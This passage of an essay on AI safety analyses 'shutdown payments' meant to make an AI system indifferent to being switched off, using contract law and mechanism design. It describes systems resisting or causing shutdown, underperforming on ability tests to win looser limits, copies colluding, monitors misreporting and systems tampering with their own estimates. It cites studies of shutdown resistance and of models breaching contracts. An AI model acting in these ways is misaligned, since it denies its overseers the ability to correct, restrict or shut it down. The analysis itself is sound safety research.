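|---|---|---|---|
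| Don't let the recipient set the baseline | A paper mill bought extra power while the grid operator was measuring its usual purchases | Yes. A system can arrange for shutdown to follow only bad results, which raises the average that sets its payment | Inference |
| Don't tie the payment to the recipient's report | A neighbour who lost £20 from a car park could have claimed £29 | Yes, if designers ask the system for a figure. The correction term avoids this by using what the system actually expects | Bergemann and colleagues on reports by AI agents; inference for shutdown payments |
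| Expect collusion | Two residents could get a harmful project built by exaggerating together | Yes, if one system's report affects another's payment | Bergemann and colleagues mention the risk among AI agents; inference for shutdown payments |
| Expect valuation errors | Judges gave Mr Forsyth £2,500 for his shallow pool without working out what the depth was worth to him | Yes. An error in either direction can give a system a reason to interfere | Inference |

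Another lesson that carries over is to fix a bad baseline by basing the payment on something the recipient can do little to influence. Bond contracts use government interest rates, and Armstrong's detonator used a random event.

Valuation errors matter more for an AI system than for most people, because a system may be able to interfere while giving up almost nothing. Thornley proved an extreme version of this, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* restates. A system that even slightly prefers carrying on to shutting down will reliably prevent the button from being pressed, and one that prefers shutting down will reliably cause it to be pressed. The proof assumes, among other things, that the system cares only about the results of its actions and doesn't mind tampering with the button.

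A system that disliked tampering would leave designers some room for error. Suppose it would give up 5 points to avoid tampering, and tampering would cut the chance of shutdown from 30% to zero. The payment could then be up to 16.7 points too low before the system tampered. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train this dislike into a system. Thorstad replies that a system that cares about people's wishes would probably have it anyway once they had asked it to stop.

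Payments that reward honesty also work only if the recipient understands them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested language models in small markets that pair members of two groups according to their stated preferences. Rules that make honesty the best strategy brought the results closer to what the designer intended. But how truth-telling rates compared across rules depended on the model, and the rules may have been too complicated for some models to follow. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) includes a sealed-bid auction with Clarke–Groves payments, in which honesty also depended on the model.

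### When nobody knows what the system wants

To set an indifference payment, someone has to know what the recipient stands to lose. Bergemann and colleagues study what designers can achieve when they know neither what an AI agent wants nor what it can do. The agent first makes a report, which might be an answer in an interview or a score on a test. The designers fix in advance how its rewards or permissions will depend on that report and on what it does next. They have to make honesty and obedience worthwhile together, because an agent might lie first to disobey later.

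Designers have one advantage when they test an agent, which is that it can deliberately do worse than its abilities allow but not better. Whether this helps depends on which agents are the problem.

Suppose the right amount to spend on a task is equally likely to be anything up to £1,000, and only the agent can see what it is. A weak agent can't spend more than £700 and tends to overspend by £100. A strong agent can spend any amount and tends to overspend by £400. In the model that Bergemann and colleagues use, a designer who could tell them apart would limit the strong agent to £600 and let the weak one spend its full £700. But the strong agent can deliberately fail a test of its ability and get the weak agent's higher limit. If the two are equally likely, the designer can do no better than a £700 limit for both, which it could set without the test.

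If their faults are swapped, so that the weak agent overspends by £400 and the strong one by £100, the best limits are £600 for the weak agent and £900 for the strong one. The weak agent would prefer the £900 limit but can't pass the test, so the designer does as well as if she had known which agent was which.

A shutdown payment based on test scores could fail in the same way (this is an inference). If high scores bring tighter restrictions, a system that can earn 100 points may pretend that it can earn only 60. Designers would then set its payment at 60 points, so shutdown would leave it 40 points worse off and give it a reason to resist.

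### Scoring agents on each other's answers

With several agents, designers can check one report against another. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, two agents each see a high or low signal. Half the time, both signals are high and the right decision is to go ahead. The rest of the time, one signal is high, the other is low, and the right decision is to wait. Both agents always prefer to go ahead.

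The designer scores each report by how well it predicts the other agent's report. An agent with a high signal thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other agent's signal is also high. An agent with a low signal is certain that the other agent's signal is high.

| Signal the agent saw | Average score if it reports high | Average score if it reports low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| Low | 7/9 | 1 |

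In both cases, an agent gains an extra 2/9 of a point by being honest if the other agent is honest too. The designer then subtracts whatever the agent says it would gain from the chosen action, so the agent has no stake in the decision. The designer also rules out every other action by attaching an unlimited penalty to it.

In general, subtracting what an agent says it would gain gives it a reason to understate the amount. The designer can overcome this by multiplying the score. If an agent could gain 10 points from such a lie, multiplying the score by more than 45 would make honesty worth more. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if agents with different values or abilities also hold different beliefs about each other, designers can get them to do anything they are capable of. But designers need to know what each possible kind of agent would believe about the others, which is a lot to know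 about AI systems whose values are unknown.

The proof also covers only one agent lying alone, and Bergemann and colleagues leave collusion to future work. If both agents in their example colluded by always reporting a high signal, each would score 7/9, compared with an average of 2/3 for honesty, and they would go ahead even when they should wait. Either agent could score a full point by breaking the agreement and reporting low, so two strangers might not trust each other enough to collude. Two copies of the same model might, because each could expect the other to reason exactly as it did.

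### Asking a second system

Courts and councils that distrust a claimant can consult a surveyor, and designers could similarly use another AI system to report the first one's preferences. In the version that Bergemann and colleagues analyse, a strong agent has to choose a number, and the right answer is between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent prefers a number 0.3 too high. A weaker system, the monitor, observes and reports this bias, and the designer adjusts the agent's rewards to cancel the reported amount.

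The monitor may be biased too. If it prefers a number 0.1 too high, it will report an agent's bias of 0.3 as 0.2, so that the uncorrected 0.1 leads the agent to the number the monitor wants.

Bergemann and colleagues prevent this by also allowing the agent two extreme choices, such as 1.8. They set the rewards so that the agent picks one only if the monitor misreports. If the monitor falsely reported 0.2, the agent would choose 1.8 a tenth of the time. The monitor's average loss, measured as the squared distance from the number it wants, would rise from 0.01 to about 0.056, so the monitor does better by telling the truth. The designer needs only a rough limit on how biased the monitor might be.

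This is clever, but it depends on the monitor seeing the agent's bias perfectly. An honest mistake of 0.1 would make the agent choose 1.8 just as often as the lie would. If the extreme choice did real damage, designers would be taking a large risk to discourage a small bias. The payments to power plants suggest that honest mistakes are common, since NESO still has to allow wind farms an error of 3% of their capacity.

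Bergemann and colleagues also point out that their framework is static. It lets designers treat a system's whole working life as a single choice, but it doesn't cover designers who change the rewards as they learn from the system's behaviour. A shutdown payment for work that rises in value from 100 points to 300 needs that kind of change.

### Free points and no judge

The budget problem that troubled Vickrey doesn't carry over to AI shutdown. Selling Erika's piano with Clarke–Groves payments required £200 from an outsider, but an AI system's reward isn't money, so nobody has to fund it. Designers can also multiply a score by 45, which no council could afford to do with money.

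But mistakes are easier to miss when rewards are points instead of money. A university that promises a football coach $75 million knows it may have to pay, and California's grid operator could see its overpayments in its accounts. If designers give a system far too many points for shutting down, there is no financial loss to alert them. Large rewards also magnify small errors. If a designer is slightly wrong about what the agents believe, so that a lie scores a little better than the truth, multiplying the scores by 45 makes the gain from lying 45 times as large. Holtman's penalty of 10,000 points had a similar drawback, because it left his system open to threats.

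Contracts also depend on an outsider who can settle disputes. Brian Kelly could ask a Louisiana court whether his university had dismissed him. An AI system whose goal contains the payment acts immediately on its own reading of the terms, and its designers can't ask a judge to rule on what they meant. Suppose its operators pause it for a week, move it to slower computers or replace it with a newer version. If the system doesn't count the change as shutdown, it expects no payment and has the usual reasons to resist. However, the system gets its whole credit automatically, whereas the coal buyer had to spend $600 in legal costs to collect $1,500.

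The hardest difference to deal with is that an AI system may be able to change its own expectations. A wind farm operator who exaggerates a forecast still knows roughly how hard the wind will blow. Suppose the compensation for shutdown is based on how many points the system expects from continuing when someone presses the button. A system that expects 100 points could alter how it makes that estimate, so that the figure is 200 by the time of the press. Shutdown would then give it 100 points too many, and the system would have a reason to bring shutdown about.

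NESO can compare a wind farm's forecasts with meter readings from other days, but designers of shutdown payments would need to read the system's own estimate from inside it or stop the system from tampering with that estimate. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that the payment has to match what the system itself expects, even if its expectations are wrong, so designers can't use an outside valuation. These three differences are inferences about shutdown payments, although Bergemann and colleagues do rely on free and unlimited rewards in their proof.

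### Does a language model have a value to compensate?

The collector who valued an item at $250 presumably valued it the same the next day, but language models may not be so consistent. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and changed only the task the models were doing at the time. The tasks were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or simply answering the question. The experiment covered more than 1.2 million choices.

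The models mostly kept the same broad ranking of different kinds of outcome, but the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. Changing the task made much more difference than rewording the question. Choices about self-preservation were among the more sensitive, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to set a shutdown payment.

For example, the system that needed 48 points to be indifferent to shutdown would need about 119 if a new task multiplied that figure by 2.47, so a fixed payment of 48 would fall 71 short. A tracking payment would do better because the system would recalculate it using its values at the time. That would work only if the system still held those values when it decided whether to resist.

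More capable models may be less stable, though the five models tested are too few to establish a trend. In a related test, Trhlik and colleagues had the models rank 15 countries on six traits, from life expectancy to "vibes". For each trait they compared every pair of tasks, making 60 comparisons per model. The smallest model's choices differed significantly in 15 comparisons, while those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most sensitive model, differed significantly in 33.

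These choices were also hypothetical and made during a writing task. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what Reddit users would like to read without changing how it would act if someone tried to shut it down. The results are stronger evidence that questionnaires can't give designers a reliable figure than that no such figure exists.

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, points out that the same model can rank two outcomes in opposite orders under two different prompts, so even the sign of the correct payment might depend on the prompt. Bergemann and colleagues accept that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, and suggest reading their results as applying to one prompt at a time. That reading is awkward for shutdown, because a request to shut down is itself part of the prompt and could change the value that the payment was supposed to match.

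*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) and *ShutdownMod* both report that some language models resist shutdown in tests, at rates that vary widely with the model and the situation. If those differences reflect how much a model values continuing, a fixed payment that was right in one situation would be too high in another and would give the model a reason to seek shutdown there.

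### Language models as contracting parties

Payments can guide a system only if it responds to them, and experiments with contracts give some idea of how language models respond. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol play caterers and their customers. In one part of the experiment, the models carried out 180 ready-made contracts, with payments and deliveries alternating over 11 weeks. Their partner was a program that kept its side of the contract until it detected a breach. No court awarded damages.

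As caterers, Claude Opus 5 broke 41.7% of the contracts, GPT-5.6-Sol 28.9% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 16.1%. The program broke 2.8% in the same role. As a customer, GPT-5.6-Sol broke about 90%, usually by withholding the last payment after receiving all the food. The models broke contracts about as often when the terms were easy to meet as when they were hard.

One Claude Opus 5 caterer delivered everything it owed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients. It then stopped because it calculated that it would lose less by giving up the payments. This resembles efficient breach, except that without damages the caterer had no reason to consider the customer's loss. A customer who withholds the last payment, like the buyer who takes the rare book and refuses to pay, does not free any resources for a better use.

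The main instructions told the models to maximise their own gain, so the breaches may reflect obedience more than bad faith. When Sajja and colleagues told the models not to break a contract first, or gave them reasons to protect a continuing relationship, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models also earned less, and with both changes the caterers did considerably worse than the program.

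This suggests that language models can respond to incentives described in a prompt, at least when told to pursue their own gain. It doesn't show that they would accept compensation instead of carrying on, because the experiment didn't provide any. A plain instruction also changed their behaviour a great deal, as it did for most of the models in the shutdown tests.

The negotiations give more reason to expect valuation errors. Models reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts, but 15.1% of the contracts would leave at least one side worse off than no deal. Most of these bad contracts came when prices and deliveries were very unpredictable. In one such setting, only three of the nine model pairings produced deals that benefited both sides on average. A model that misjudges the value of a few weeks of catering could also misjudge what it would lose by shutting down, so designers shouldn't rely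 on it to negotiate its own fixed payment.

The models also wrote no terms for late or missing deliveries unless their instructions encouraged them to, even though such terms could have made the contracts more valuable and the models had no compensation to make them careless. In the safe-stop example, the system installs its safe stop whenever it bears the loss from an unprepared shutdown, but this assumes that it thinks about the shutdown at all.
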